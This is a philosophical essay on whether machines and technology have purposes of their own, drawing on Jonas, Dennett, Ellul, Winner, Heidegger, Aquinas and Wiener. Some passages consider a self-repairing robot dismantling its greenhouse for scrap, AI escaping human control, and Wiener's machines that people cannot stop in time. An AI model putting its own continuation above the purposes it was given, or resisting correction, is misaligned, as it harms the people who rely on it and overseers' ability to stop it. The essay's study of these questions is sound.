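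Some cyberneticians did take survival seriously. Ross Ashby, who built a self-adjusting machine called the homeostat, told a conference in 1952 that he would treat an organism as a mechanism whose basic task is to keep itself alive. He compared the organism's internal regulation to keeping the readings on a ship's dials within a certain range. Nahas objects that these readings have nothing to do with whether the ship continues to exist. More generally, he argues that the cyberneticians' machines lacked the essential feature of homeostasis, which is that it keeps an organism alive.

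The second and third premises are more open to doubt than the fifth. A woman who plants an oak for people who will live long after her has a purpose, though her survival does not depend on the oak. Jonas could answer that things can matter to her only because she is alive and has needs, but that once they can, she may come to care about things that do her no good. He would then have to explain why caring could not start in some other way, in something that never had such needs.

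A precarious existence does not guarantee a purpose either. A candle flame lasts only as long as it burns, and it keeps itself burning by melting wax and drawing in oxygen, but it does not have the purpose of staying lit. This does not refute Jonas, who needs precarious existence only as a necessary condition, but it shows that something more is required. Jonas looked for it in experience. As living bodies, we know from the inside what it is to need something, and he held that only life can recognise life. That offers little help to someone who wants a test that would work on a machine.

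### Parts that produce one another

A more usable test goes back to Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Kant observed that a tree produces itself in three ways: it produces other trees of its kind, it grows by turning what it absorbs into its own substance, and its parts keep one another going, since the leaves feed the tree that bears them. In a watch, one wheel moves another but does not produce it, and the watch cannot replace a lost wheel. Kant called a thing a natural purpose if its parts exist for the sake of the whole and also produce and sustain one another. He thought that we cannot make sense of organisms without judging them as if they had ends, but he did not claim to know that they do.

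The biologist Ernst Mayr believed in 1974 that genetics had solved the problem. In his account, as Nahas describes it, a process is goal-directed if a program directs it, and in organisms that program is a product of natural selection. This explains how a hen's egg reliably becomes a chicken. It is less useful for separating organisms from machines, because machines run programs too.

Organisational accounts return to Kant's idea and try to state it without the "as if". In the version Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published in 2009, a part has a function if it meets three conditions. The part helps maintain its system's organisation, that organisation produces and maintains the part, and the system contains different parts that contribute in different ways. A heart qualifies because it pumps blood to tissues that keep the body alive, and the body keeps the heart supplied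 and repaired. A candle flame maintains itself to some extent, but it fails the last condition because it has no division of labour.

Such an account gives Jonas's talk of need a physical meaning. An organism's activity is one of the conditions of its existence, and its end is to maintain those conditions. Unlike a theory based on selection, this account depends on how the system is organised now. So the heart of the accidental double that troubled Millikan would have a function as soon as the heart and the body were keeping each other going.

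In a 2023 paper on cybernetics and naturalised teleology, Carl Sachs agrees with Jonas that cybernetics failed to give a scientific account of purpose. But he thinks science can give one, and that recent work on biological organisation has done so. He therefore advises scientists who study the mind as an activity of living organisms to do without Jonas's appeal to lived experience, though he leaves open whether a broader philosophy of nature might still need it. Dropping that appeal improves Jonas's argument in one respect, since a biologist can check whether the parts of a system maintain one another. It also makes the argument more vulnerable, because an engineer might one day build such a system.

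Nahas is less satisfied with the organisational approach. He thinks it concentrates on how purposes come to exist physically and covers too little of what they explain. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is not, on any simple reading, maintaining itself, yet its journey is clearly purposeful. Defenders can answer that the salmon's organisation continues in its offspring. Nahas prefers to say that an agent pursues a way of life, made up of goal-directed activities that fit together over its whole life cycle. In his view, artefacts have functions only because they contribute to some agent's goals, so it is a mistake to try to work out what purposes are by starting from artefacts such as torpedoes.

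### Dennett's vending machine

Daniel Dennett rejected the assumption that organisms have purposes of their own while machines have only derived ones. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and it releases a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, but we call that a mistake because the machine's job is to detect quarters.

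In an example of Dennett's, the owner of a vending machine built to accept American quarters ships it to Panama, where it works because the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight as a quarter. Once people rely on it to accept quarter-balboas, the state that used to register quarters registers quarter-balboas, and accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. For a while after the move, there may be no right answer about which coin it is detecting. Dennett concluded that the machine's state has no "real" meaning beyond the job it is doing for someone.

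Most people would accept this about drinks machines. Dennett thought it also holds for frogs and for us. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he imagined zookeepers rescuing some frogs from extinction and feeding them by firing food pellets past them. The frogs' eyes once detected flies, but after some generations in the zoo it seems right to say that they detect pellets. Again, the change need not have happened at an exact moment. Natural selection gave the frog's eye its job, as the owner did for the machine. If a purpose that comes from elsewhere is not really one's own, then human purposes are not our own either.

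Daniel Dennett uses a thought experiment about a robot to argue that human purposes are derived, as a machine's are. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to hibernate until then in a capsule that a giant robot will protect. Nobody can foresee what the robot will meet in four hundred years, so you have to build it to find its own energy, avoid danger and set its own intermediate goals. It may start projects you would have thought foolish, or another robot may persuade it to give up its mission. You would still say that its purposes all derive from yours. But biologists describe animals, including us, as survival machines built by and for their genes. If so, our purposes derive from our genes in roughly the way the robot's derive from you.

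Dennett's comparison shows that an end can come from elsewhere without remaining under its source's control. People use contraception, for example, though it is of no use to their genes. His opponents can reply that natural selection, unlike the sleeper in the capsule, wants nothing, so a frog could not have borrowed its end from anyone. They can also question the parallel between the frogs and the drinks machine. If the keepers switched to plastic pellets, the frogs would starve, whatever the keepers intended. If the machine's owner decides to accept slugs, the slugs are no longer mistakes, and the machine is unaffected. The owner decides what counts as success for the machine, while the frog's own body determines it for the frog. Dennett could accept all of this and add that selection also made the body and its needs.

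### A robot that repairs itself

Gonzalo Génova and Ignacio Quintanilla argue that no amount of complexity would give a machine an end of its own. In their view, a mechanical system is a machine only if somebody designed it for a purpose, and fully understanding a machine requires knowing that purpose as well as its structure. The purpose explains why the components are there, but it is not itself a component that pushes against the others. They conclude that a machine's finality (its being for something) always comes from outside, whereas human beings can set their own ends.

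This standard is stricter than Jonas's, since frogs have needs but presumably do not propose ends to themselves. It comes close to requiring full autonomy, which Wolfhart Totschnig has argued a machine could have. Génova and Quintanilla's claim is also partly a matter of definition. If "machine" means something whose end comes from outside, then an engineered thing that proposed its own ends would not refute them, because it would no longer count as a machine.

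A robot that looks after a greenhouse shows where these positions differ. If it tends the tomatoes and returns to a charger when its battery runs low, Rosenblueth and colleagues would call both activities purposeful. Jonas would point out that a robot with a flat battery is still a robot, and that somebody can recharge it months later. If the robot could also replace its worn parts from a shelf of spares, it might contain no original components after ten years. On the organisational account, it would still not have a purpose of its own, because a factory produces the parts and the robot only fits them.

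Finally, suppose that the robot makes its own parts from scrap, including the parts of the workshop that makes them. Its memory fades unless the robot keeps refreshing it, so nobody can restart the robot after a long stop. This robot has to keep running to exist, so Jonas's fifth premise is false of it, and his argument no longer shows that it lacks a purpose of its own. He could still insist that it feels no want, but then his case would depend on whether the robot has inner experience, which we can't settle by watching it repair itself. An organisational theorist would find it harder to deny the robot a purpose of its own. Its parts maintain the whole, the whole produces the parts, and different parts do different work, so it seems to have an intrinsic end. Dennett would not expect to find a point along the way where borrowed purposes turned into real ones.

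Engineers gave the robot its goal of self-repair, as Génova and Quintanilla can point out, but origin alone cannot make an end external. Rosenblueth and colleagues remark that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory. People might synthesise a cat to catch mice, but it would still get hungry, and the hunger would be its own. Anyone who accepts this must distinguish the cat from the scrap-fed robot by something other than human manufacture. Feeling, growth and the ability to reproduce are possible differences, but each needs an argument.

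No existing AI system is much like the scrap-fed robot. A trained model needs power stations, chip factories and technicians to keep running, and it produces none of them. The model, the factories and the technicians could together be called a system that maintains itself, but that system would include a great many people, so its purpose could hardly be one that the model had adopted against them.

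### What a machine could lose

These views differ on when a machine loses its purpose. For Rosenblueth and colleagues, a torpedo loses its purpose when its sensor fails and nothing corrects its course. A torpedo that locks on to the wrong ship still has its purpose in their sense, because it is still homing on a target. The navy would disagree, and Wiener, one of those colleagues, warned in 1960 about machines whose purpose is not the one people really want.

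If Jonas is right about existing machines, or Génova and Quintanilla are right about machines in general, then a machine cannot lose a purpose as a person loses a vocation, because it never had one. People can lose the use of a machine, but an autonomous machine that no longer does what anyone wants has not acquired an aim of its own, any more than a boat that has slipped its mooring has. It may still be expensive and dangerous, since a machine can do harm without having a stake in anything, as the torpedo does when it sinks a ship.

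On the organisational account, a machine could come to have an end of its own, which would be to keep itself going. It need not lose its human purpose. A carthorse has ends of its own and still serves the carter, and the greenhouse robot could repair itself at night and tend tomatoes during the day. The human purpose is at risk only if the two ends conflict. If scrap ran short and the robot started dismantling the greenhouse for metal, for instance, we could say, almost literally, that it had replaced our end with its own.

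Dennett would allow the same description without requiring the machine to maintain itself to any particular degree. A machine's purpose can change because people start using it for something else, as happened with the drinks machine, or through its own choices over centuries, as might happen with the giant robot. In either case, there may be a long period when nobody can correctly say either that the machine still has its old purpose or that it has lost it.

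## The argument that technology as a whole has no end

A machine can have a purpose even if technology as a whole has none. *The Technological System* (1977), by the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, argues that technology as a whole has none in a chapter called "Causal Progression and Absence of Finality". Ellul counted methods of planning, advertising and running an office as technology, along with machines. He thought all of these had grown together into one system that now surrounds people much as nature once did.

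Ellul accepted that individual techniques have ends. *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique* (Heystee, 2023) quotes a definition from his earlier book, *The Technological Society* (1954), in which a technique is an operation that follows a method to reach a particular end. Irrigation, for example, meets that definition. But Ellul claimed that no end explains why the whole system develops as it does, and that debating which ends technology ought to serve has no effect on the system.

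### Pushed from behind

Ellul writes that technology "never advances toward anything but because it is pushed from behind". He thinks engineers take a new step because their materials, instruments and skills make it possible, and a use for it turns up later. Most people assume the reverse, that somebody wants something and engineers then find a way to provide it.

The early history of coal and steam fits this description well. Steam engines pumped water out of mines, the mines supplied coal for engines and furnaces, and the furnaces supplied iron for more engines. Each step made the next one easier, and nobody needed to be aiming at an industrial society. Ellul takes the example from the historian Maurice Daumas, who thought that technology has an internal logic distinct from that of social and economic history.

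Some of Ellul's other examples are weaker. He says that nobody was looking for a transparent, unbreakable, heatproof plastic when chemists came up with Makrolon, a polycarbonate, although it seemed indispensable once it existed. But one of the chemists who first made polycarbonate, Daniel Fox of General Electric, was trying to develop better insulation for wires, so he did have an end, even though the material he found was useful for others. Ellul also says that people flew to the Moon because advances in radio, fuels, metals and electronics had made it possible. Yet when President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had sent only one man into space, for fifteen minutes. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and most of the means were developed after he set the goal.

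Ellul has a partial reply, because he separates ultimate ends from medium-term objectives and from the immediate goals of people at work. He agrees that technology has objectives, but he thinks only specialists can set workable ones, by identifying what is just beyond their current abilities and trying to achieve it. He says the results are feeble when politicians, administrators or investors tell researchers what to find. Apollo is a serious problem for that claim, since a politician set both the objective and the deadline, even if he took advice from engineers first.

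### The ends Ellul rejects

Scientists and engineers usually say first that the purpose of technical progress is happiness, but Ellul finds that none of them can say what kind of happiness they mean. He adds that technology might undermine this answer. A doctor at one symposium predicted that drugs would let people modify emotions, desires and thoughts. If a drug could make people happy in utter poverty, there would be no reason to go on promising them comfort, health and food. Ellul finds "the realisation of man" no better as an answer, because people would first have to agree on what sort of person to produce, such as a freer one or a more cooperative one, and he sees no prospect of that.

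Technology produces growth, but Ellul denies that growth is its end. He says people began to treat growth as an ideal only after technical progress had produced it, so they have mistaken a result for an aim. He also rejects science as the end of technology, because an engineer who applies a technique is seldom trying to discover anything. He thinks science now serves technology instead. Governments pay for science because they expect it to lead to technology, and many of the problems scientists study exist only because of earlier technology.

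Ellul's case against national greatness as the purpose of technology rests on French nuclear power. France adopted its first five-year nuclear plan in 1952. Wanting independence from the United States, it chose a French type of reactor that ran on natural uranium. In 1969 the government admitted that this choice had led to a dead end and switched to enriched uranium, which the Americans used. Ellul concludes that France had spent fifteen years and enormous sums on a policy that put politics before technology, which he says normally leads to failure.

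The example doesn't support such a broad conclusion. Graphite reactors at Marcoule produced plutonium for the first French atomic bombs, which directly served national independence. After the oil shock of 1973, France built dozens of American-type reactors to reduce its dependence on imported oil, so the government was still pursuing a form of national independence by different means.

Ellul generally sees stated ends as justifications that people add afterwards because they don't want to look like the subjects of a causal process. Some stated ends surely are. He mentions a forecast that people would one day grow algae in the upper atmosphere of Venus, and nobody developed rockets for that purpose. But a use that people discover late can still become a real end. Aspirin wasn't developed to prevent blood clots, but manufacturers now make tablets for that use. The vagueness of an end is also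 weaker evidence against it than Ellul thinks. Parents who can't define happiness may still choose a school with their children's happiness in mind.

### When the parts of a machine fit together

Ellul takes a further argument from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher who studied how machine designs evolve. According to Simondon, the parts of an early machine tend to work separately and get in one another's way, while each part of a mature machine does several jobs. In early air-cooled engines, for example, the metal fins on the cylinder head only shed heat, but in later ones they also stiffen the head. Simondon calls the mature machine "concrete" and says that its parts no longer work against one another.

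As a machine becomes more of a unit in this way, Simondon says, its external finality gives way to the internal coherence of its functioning. The functioning has an end relative to itself before it has one relative to the outside world. For example, if engineers change a part because of how it fits with the others, one can explain the change without mentioning any goal outside the machine. Ellul applies Simondon's idea to technology in general.

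This explains much about how the fins got their shape, but it gives no reason to think the engine is no longer for driving a motorcycle. Engineers judge how well the parts fit together partly by how much power the engine delivers, and they care about power because riders want to get somewhere. The engine also fails Kant's test for a natural purpose, since the fins help it run but neither produce nor repair the other parts.

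### Why an agreed end might be worse

Ellul thinks the real danger would be for people to choose an end for technology and insist on it. His example is the architect Yona Friedman. On Ellul's account, Friedman held that the human brain distorts reality and ought to work more like a computer, without feelings or irrational impulses, and that chemistry could help to achieve this. Friedman also wanted city-dwellers to choose the form of their own cities, but apparently only after conditioning had made their reactions predictable. If intellectuals approved of an ideal like this and the public went along with it, technology would finally have an end, but the end would be of the same nature as the technology, and the system would close.

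Ellul seems to reason that people can keep some distance from technology as long as it is only a collection of means, because they can still notice that it isn't giving them what they want. They would lose that distance if everyone took the system's own end to be obviously right. This is plausible for Friedman's ideal, which involves altering people to suit the machinery. It is much less plausible for the eradication of smallpox, an end that governments agreed on and achieved in the 1970s without altering anyone to suit machinery. Ellul could answer that eradicating smallpox was the end of one campaign and not of technology as a whole, but then his warning applies only to very ambitious ends.

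### Ends that follow the means

The American political theorist Langdon Winner defends a more cautious version of Ellul's view in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He accepts that all technologies are originally designed for a purpose, and that people want things and make decisions at every stage. But he argues that the relation between people and their technology is not always the one we expect. He calls the problem reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

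School testing is one of Winner's clearest cases. An education has many aims, but a computer-marked test can measure only what a pupil can show by filling in squares with a pencil. Since a lot depends on the results, pupils practise for the test and teachers neglect what it leaves out. Winner reports a worry in the United States that basic writing skills were deteriorating because multiple-choice exams didn't measure them, which could happen without anyone deciding that writing was unimportant.

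Large organisations can adapt ends more deliberately. Winner describes five patterns: they control their markets, influence the politicians who are supposed to regulate them, look for a new mission to suit their equipment, stimulate the needs they supply, or find a crisis that justifies their expansion. After NASA had landed people on the Moon, it proposed a space shuttle, asteroid colonies and journeys to several planets. Winner says the underlying argument was always that the team and its equipment should not be broken up. Power companies combined the last two patterns by advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis.

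Winner doesn't call the resulting needs false. Someone who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one. But if the want depends on the companies that satisfy it, satisfying it is poor evidence that people's purposes direct the technology. Winner admits that human wants have always depended partly on what was available, so his argument rests on how much deliberate manipulation there is now. He gives familiar examples of this manipulation but no measurements of its extent.

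Reverse adaptation is also different from having no end. NASA's managers wanted their agency to survive, and aircraft workers in Seattle wanted to keep their jobs. These are ordinary human ends, even if taxpayers thought they were paying for something else. Such efforts also sometimes fail. Winner mentions the American supersonic airliner as a project of this kind, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971.

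### Heidegger's chalice

Ellul and Winner both ask whether technology is still a means to human ends. In *The Question Concerning Technology*, an essay based on a 1953 lecture, Heidegger thinks this is the wrong question to start with. He agrees that technology can correctly be defined as a means and a human activity. Even a jet aircraft is a means to ends that people set. But he thinks a correct definition can miss what is essential to a thing, and that this one does because it relies on the notions of means, end and cause without examining them.

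Heidegger examines those notions through Aristotle's four causes, using a silver chalice for a religious rite as his example. He objects that the usual account treats causing as producing effects, with the silversmith as the model. He says that for the Greeks, a thing's causes were whatever it was indebted to. The chalice is indebted to the silver for its material and to the form for looking like a chalice rather than a brooch.

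The chalice is indebted above all to its *telos*, the Greek word for an end. Heidegger says that translating the word as "aim" or "purpose" misinterprets it. He takes it to mean what gives a thing its bounds and so completes it. The chalice belongs to the realm of consecration before anyone makes it, and this determines what it will be. The silversmith considers the other three causes and brings them together.

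Aristotle offers some support for this, since he thinks that ends don't require deliberation. But in his example of walking for the sake of health, the walker has an aim in the most ordinary sense. One might add that the chalice has its place in a rite because people intend to perform it.

Heidegger is troubled by how things appear to people who use modern technology. When an old wooden bridge joins the banks of the Rhine, the river still appears as a river. Once there is a hydroelectric plant, the Rhine appears as a supplier of water pressure. The pressure turns turbines, which drive generators, which feed a network that holds electricity ready for further use. He calls things that count only as available for further use "standing-reserve".

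Heidegger and Ellul make different claims, although Heidegger's chain, in which everything is for something further, sounds like Ellul's system without an end. Heidegger accepts that people set the ends of power stations, but denies that we can learn from this what is distinctive about modern technology. They also disagree about where modern technology came from. Heystee points out that Heidegger sees it as the final expression of a destiny going back thousands of years, whereas Ellul attributes it to five conditions that happened to coincide around the end of the eighteenth century, including population growth and a suitable economy.

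### Choices and interests

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects that theories like Ellul's overlook the choices people make about technology. Several designs will usually work, so efficiency alone seldom determines the choice, which depends on the interests of the people with influence. Feenberg's best-known example is the boilers of American steamboats, which killed or injured thousands of people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Shipowners objected to the cost of safer boilers, passengers kept travelling, and Congress did not impose effective rules until 1852. Later engineers treated those safety standards as part of what a boiler is, rather than as a sacrifice of efficiency.

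Social constructivists, who study how different groups shape the design of an artefact, make a similar case about the bicycle. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described in 1984 how athletic young men admired the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and danger, while many women and older men thought it would throw them over the handlebars. Air-filled tyres were first introduced to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists, who didn't mind vibration, laughed at the tyres until people started winning races on them. Nobody could have calculated the best design while riders disagreed about what a bicycle was for.

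That damages Ellul's claim that technical decisions are automatic. In his 1954 book, as Heystee explains, Ellul holds that once the calculations are done, choosing the most efficient method is no more a decision than determining whether four is greater than three. But efficiency is a ratio of output to input. Before an engineer can compare two pumps, somebody has to decide whether to count litres per unit of fuel or litres per hour of a labourer's time, and whether flooding the neighbour's field counts against a pump. Choosing a measure introduces an end. Ellul could answer that people now adopt the same few measures without thinking. If so, technology still has ends, though nobody has examined them, which is a good reason for concern.

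A 2024 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* also argues that technology is less autonomous than Ellul suggested. It uses Aristotle's terms, holding that the final cause of a machine is to help someone satisfy needs and wants, which are "rather finite". The paper compares the evolution of technology to a ball falling through a Galton board, an upright board whose pegs knock the ball left or right. The ball may take many paths, but gravity always pulls it downwards. The paper claims that society, with its moral, economic and political assumptions, exerts a similar pull on technology.

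The paper usefully distinguishes a machine's owners from its users, who may want different things from it. But Ellul could have used the comparison with the ball himself. Gravity makes the ball fall without giving it an end, so a technology that moved in the same way would move from causes alone. He could also accept that each machine serves somebody's wants while denying that technology as a whole has an end. The claim that wants are finite challenges him more directly, but it needs a defence against Winner's evidence that companies create wants to match their products.

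### Ellul and the fear of uncontrolled AI

Heystee applies Ellul's theory to warnings from Nick Bostrom and others that a future AI system might escape human control. Heystee doesn't dismiss these warnings, but thinks they distract from a loss of control that has already happened. Heystee defines something as out of control if it behaves contrary to human interests or purposes and there is no obvious way to make it serve them again. A "rogue" AI would be an identifiable machine that opposed people. The technological society is out of control without being rogue, because it shapes what people want until most of them cooperate, and there is no machine that anyone could switch off.

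Heystee uses AI research itself as an example. On the Ellulian account, image recognition and language processing came from a need to process the huge quantities of data that earlier techniques had produced, not from curiosity or the hope of profit, and the same pressure will continue whatever critics say about a pause. Heystee supports this with Ellul's claim that nuclear research had to pass through the atomic bomb before it could reach industrial energy. The history only partly fits that claim. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb exploded. The bomb came before the power station largely because a government at war was paying for the research. Canada later developed its own power reactors without ever building a bomb.

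Heystee's version of the theory is also in tension with Ellul's later one. Heystee says that the technological society pursues maximum efficiency as its end, while *The Technological System* denies that technology has any end at all. Critics can object that efficiency is the wrong end, but if technology has no end, it follows only that nobody directs it, which is equally true of the English language and not alarming in itself. Technology is out of control in Heystee's sense only if it also works against people's interests, and the lack of an overall end is no evidence that it does.

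### From no planner to no common end

Ellul is surely right that nobody planned technology as a whole. But this shows that technology has no common end only if a thing needs a planner to have an end, and Aristotle and Millikan both deny that it does. A footpath across a field, for example, has an end although nobody laid it out. Walkers take the shortest way to the station, the grass wears away, and eventually there is a path for getting to the station.

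The path has an end because the people who walk it share one. Dentists, arms manufacturers and slot machine designers do not share an end, except in a very general sense. The fact that every technique has an end does not mean that all techniques have the same one, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not mean that everyone has the same mother. Ellul could therefore drop the argument from the lack of a planner and rely on the variety of people's ends. But this would show only that technology serves too many ends to have a common one, which is much less unsettling than his claim that it serves none.

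Theories of function give this argument mixed support. Technology as a whole has had no competitors, so on Millikan's account it has no proper function. On an organisational account, however, it might have an end, its own continuation, if mines, engines and furnaces keep one another going and the whole system maintains the parts that maintain it. But people are among those parts, and they repair the system, pay for it and sometimes shut some of it down, usually for reasons of their own.

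Even if technology as a whole has no end, a single system can have one, just as each driver in a city has a destination although the traffic as a whole has none. The irrigation controller is for watering maize, whether or not pumps, tax forms and satellites together serve any purpose. The claim that a machine acting alone loses its purpose therefore needs a separate argument. Reverse adaptation could still affect how we judge a single system. If a bank has come to want whatever its loan-scoring program can measure, the program will seem to serve the bank's purposes perfectly, and comparing its results with those purposes will not show that the purposes have changed.

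## The argument that a machine acting alone is cut off from its purpose

If an artefact gets its end from people, it may seem to lose that end once people stop directing it. In numbered steps, the argument is:

1. An artefact's end comes from an agent outside it, such as its maker or user.
2. The artefact keeps that end only while the agent directs it.
3. No outside agent directs an autonomous system.
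4. An autonomous system therefore no longer has the end that its maker or user gave it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Premise 1 is the traditional view of artefacts. Premise 3 is true of machines with operational autonomy, if directing a machine means intervening from moment to moment. That leaves premise 2, which makes an end depend on continued direction.

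Ordinary appliances count against premise 2. A family that starts the dishwasher and goes out to dinner no longer intervenes in what it does, but nobody thinks it lacks a purpose while they are out. A defender might answer that the family is still directing it, because they chose the programme and pressed the button. In that sense, though, the farmer still directs the irrigation controller, and premise 3 is false. The argument seems to work because it uses "directing" in two senses. Premise 2 is plausible only if directing a machine includes having set it going, while premise 3 is true only if directing means controlling the machine as it runs.

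### Shuttles that weave by themselves

In *Politics*, Aristotle imagines tools that work without anyone guiding them. He divides the instruments a household needs into lifeless and living ones, just as a ship's pilot has a lifeless instrument in the rudder and a living one in the lookout man. He says that if every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. He mentions the legendary statues of Daedalus and the tripods of the god Hephaestus, which entered the assembly of the gods of their own accord, and adds his own examples of a shuttle that weaves and a plectrum that plays the lyre with no hand to guide them.

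Aristotle describes this shuttle as doing its own work, weaving, although no hand guides it. The household still needs cloth, even though it no longer needs a servant to move the shuttle. This is evidence that Aristotle would have rejected premise 2, at least if directing means guiding by hand. The evidence is limited because he is explaining why households have slaves, an institution he goes on to defend, and the tools in his example still carry out their masters' will. He does not consider whether the shuttle would keep its purpose if the whole household disappeared.

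"Anticipating" goes further than "obeying". A shuttle that obeys starts when someone tells it to, whereas one that anticipates might start weaving cloaks in September because winter is coming. Nobody told it to make the cloaks, but they are still for the household. It could also predict wrongly and make cloaks that fit nobody. Whether its behaviour still serves the household's ends would then depend on how well it predicts what the household needs, not on whether anyone is supervising it.

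### The arrow after it leaves the bow

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, explains in more detail how a thing can have someone else's end. In *Question Twenty-Two* of *De veritate*, his disputed questions on truth, he says that a thing may direct itself to an end, as a man does when he walks somewhere, but only if it knows the end. Otherwise something else has to direct it, as an archer aims an arrow. He adds that a directed thing is inclined to whatever its director intends, so the arrow has the same target as the archer. In *Summa Contra Gentiles, Book III. Of Providence*, he likewise calls the target the end both for the archer and for the arrow's motion.

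The arrow is a good counterexample to premise 2, though these passages do not discuss that premise. The archer has no control over the arrow during its flight. If he died as he released it, the arrow would still fly toward the target, and an onlooker could still say whether it had hit or missed. Aristotle thought that the air kept pushing the arrow along, but the air was not aiming at anything.

Aquinas contrasts the arrow with natural things. An archer drives an arrow without giving it a form that inclines it towards the target. A stone falls because of its heaviness, a principle its maker implanted in it, so natural things in a way go to their ends themselves. The irrigation controller resembles both, since people set its end but its own circuitry keeps working towards it. If an arrow can keep its target without such circuitry, the controller should need continued direction even less.

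The arrow also appears in the Fifth Way, one of Aquinas's arguments for the existence of God. *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* sets out its premises. Natural bodies without intelligence act for an end, as we can see because they always or usually act in the same way and for the best. But a thing without intelligence does not tend to an end unless something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as the archer directs the arrow. Aquinas concludes that an intelligent being directs all natural things.

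This supports premise 1 and extends it beyond artefacts to natural things. Aristotle, by contrast, thought natural things could have ends without a mind that has those ends in view. The argument gives premise 2 much less support. An arrow needs an archer, but it does not follow that it needs one throughout its flight. Aquinas's natural examples cannot settle whether direction must continue, because he thought that God always sustains natural things, so they are never without a director.

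### Instruments that act only while someone moves them

Aquinas's theory of instruments gives better support to premise 2. *Agir en vertu d’un autre* (2022), a review of a French book of the same name about the theory, begins with a person who uses a stick to move a stone. The stick contributes something, but it could not have moved the stone alone. For Aquinas, the person is the principal agent, who acts through the stick to produce an effect beyond the stick's own capacity. Similarly, a saw has its own action, cutting, but it can help to make a bench only when a carpenter uses it. On one common reading of Aquinas, an instrument has this further power only while the principal agent is moving it.

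Aquinas's theory describes when an instrument is exercising a borrowed power. A saw in a drawer is not exercising one, because no one is using it to make a bench, but it is still for cutting. Showing that an instrument has no purpose the rest of the time would take a further argument.

A principal agent can move its instrument without pushing it, as a king moves a servant by giving him an order. Aquinas says that a bailiff acts through the king, but that a mallet does not act through the carpenter, because the bailiff is master of his own acts and the mallet is only made to act. A bailiff can collect rents a week's ride from court. An AI agent that books a journey from a written request also acts on an order, although calling it master of its own acts is much more controversial.

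The bailiff example suggests a claim that resembles premise 2 and is often true. A person who holds a power of attorney normally loses it when the person who granted it dies. If he sells the dead woman's house the next day, he is still trying to do what she asked, but without the authority to do it. Some unease about unattended machines may also be about authority. The controller may have no right to keep taking water from the river after the farmer's death. That would be a good reason to switch it off, but it wouldn't show that the controller was no longer for watering maize.

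Aquinas also contrasts the stick with a son. The stick moves the stone only while the hand moves the stick, but a son can have children after his father has died, because he begets them as a man and not as his father's son. A machine with its own power supply is more like the son than the stick, since it can keep working after its maker is gone.

But children can also choose ends of their own. A daughter raised to take over her parents' bakery may become a geologist instead. She could make that choice while her parents were still watching her every day, and a more obedient daughter might run the bakery for forty years after their deaths. An arrow cannot choose another target however far it flies. A machine could likewise drop its end under supervision or keep it without supervision, so the important question is whether it can replace its end (full autonomy), not whether it can act unsupervised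 (operational autonomy).

The absence of direction does not by itself answer any of the four questions. It does not change where a system's end came from, and the system's behaviour may still tend toward that end. People who are not directing a machine may still be able to stop it, and they may still benefit from it. However, they are less likely to notice if it stops tending toward its end, stops benefiting them or can no longer be stopped.

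### Wiener on machines that act too fast

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gives a better reason to worry. He rejects the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless people have put it in, which many took to mean that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. His evidence was a draughts (checkers) program that IBM had developed.

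The simplest game-playing machines give numerical weights to features of a position, such as the pieces won or lost and their mobility, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically analyses the record of earlier games to find which weights correspond best to winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, Wiener says, a machine could clearly beat its programmer at draughts. He concluded that such machines escape the fully effective control of their makers. The programmer could no longer foresee the machine's moves or weights but had still fixed what counted as winning, so the escape is only partial.

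Wiener's main argument is that people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished, when their criticism will come too late. He accepts that they may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. A switch to turn the machine off is not enough either, because people also need to know when to use it. He compares people without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense the position of his body.

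Wiener illustrates this with the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. If the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. Wiener also describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concludes that if people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they should make sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

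All of these machines keep the purpose that people gave them. The broom goes on carrying water and the factory goes on making bottles, which is why they do so much damage. Wiener's conclusion is therefore almost the opposite of the simple argument's, because he fears that a machine will keep pursuing its purpose after people want it to stop. His argument concerns whether people can correct a machine, and whether it benefits them when they have given it the wrong purpose.

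Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, read Wiener's paper as an early description of the value alignment problem. This is the problem of matching the values an autonomous machine uses to choose its goals to human values, which are complex and very hard to write down. This reading is reasonable but leaves out how much Wiener's warning depends on people being unable to interfere. An owner can describe what he wants rather badly without much harm if he can stop the machine at any moment and knows when he should.

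Speed alone does not cut a machine off from its purpose. Anti-lock brakes release and reapply many times a second, far faster than a driver could judge each adjustment, and they serve drivers well because engineers tested them beforehand. The bottle factory, by contrast, is hardly fast, and its owner could have looked in the warehouse. Wiener himself says that similar trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example is a scientist whose work may take generations to have its full effect, so she can only partly check whether it serves the ends she cares about.

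Wiener also argues that slave owners wanted slaves who were both clever enough to help with difficult tasks and completely subservient, and that these two wishes conflict. He thinks a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. Aristotle's self-moving tools raise the same difficulty, because the better a tool is at anticipating its owner's will, the more it decides for him. But Wiener's comparison assumes that a capable machine would have wishes of its own, as the Greek slave did, and a draughts program that beats its maker gives us no reason to believe that.

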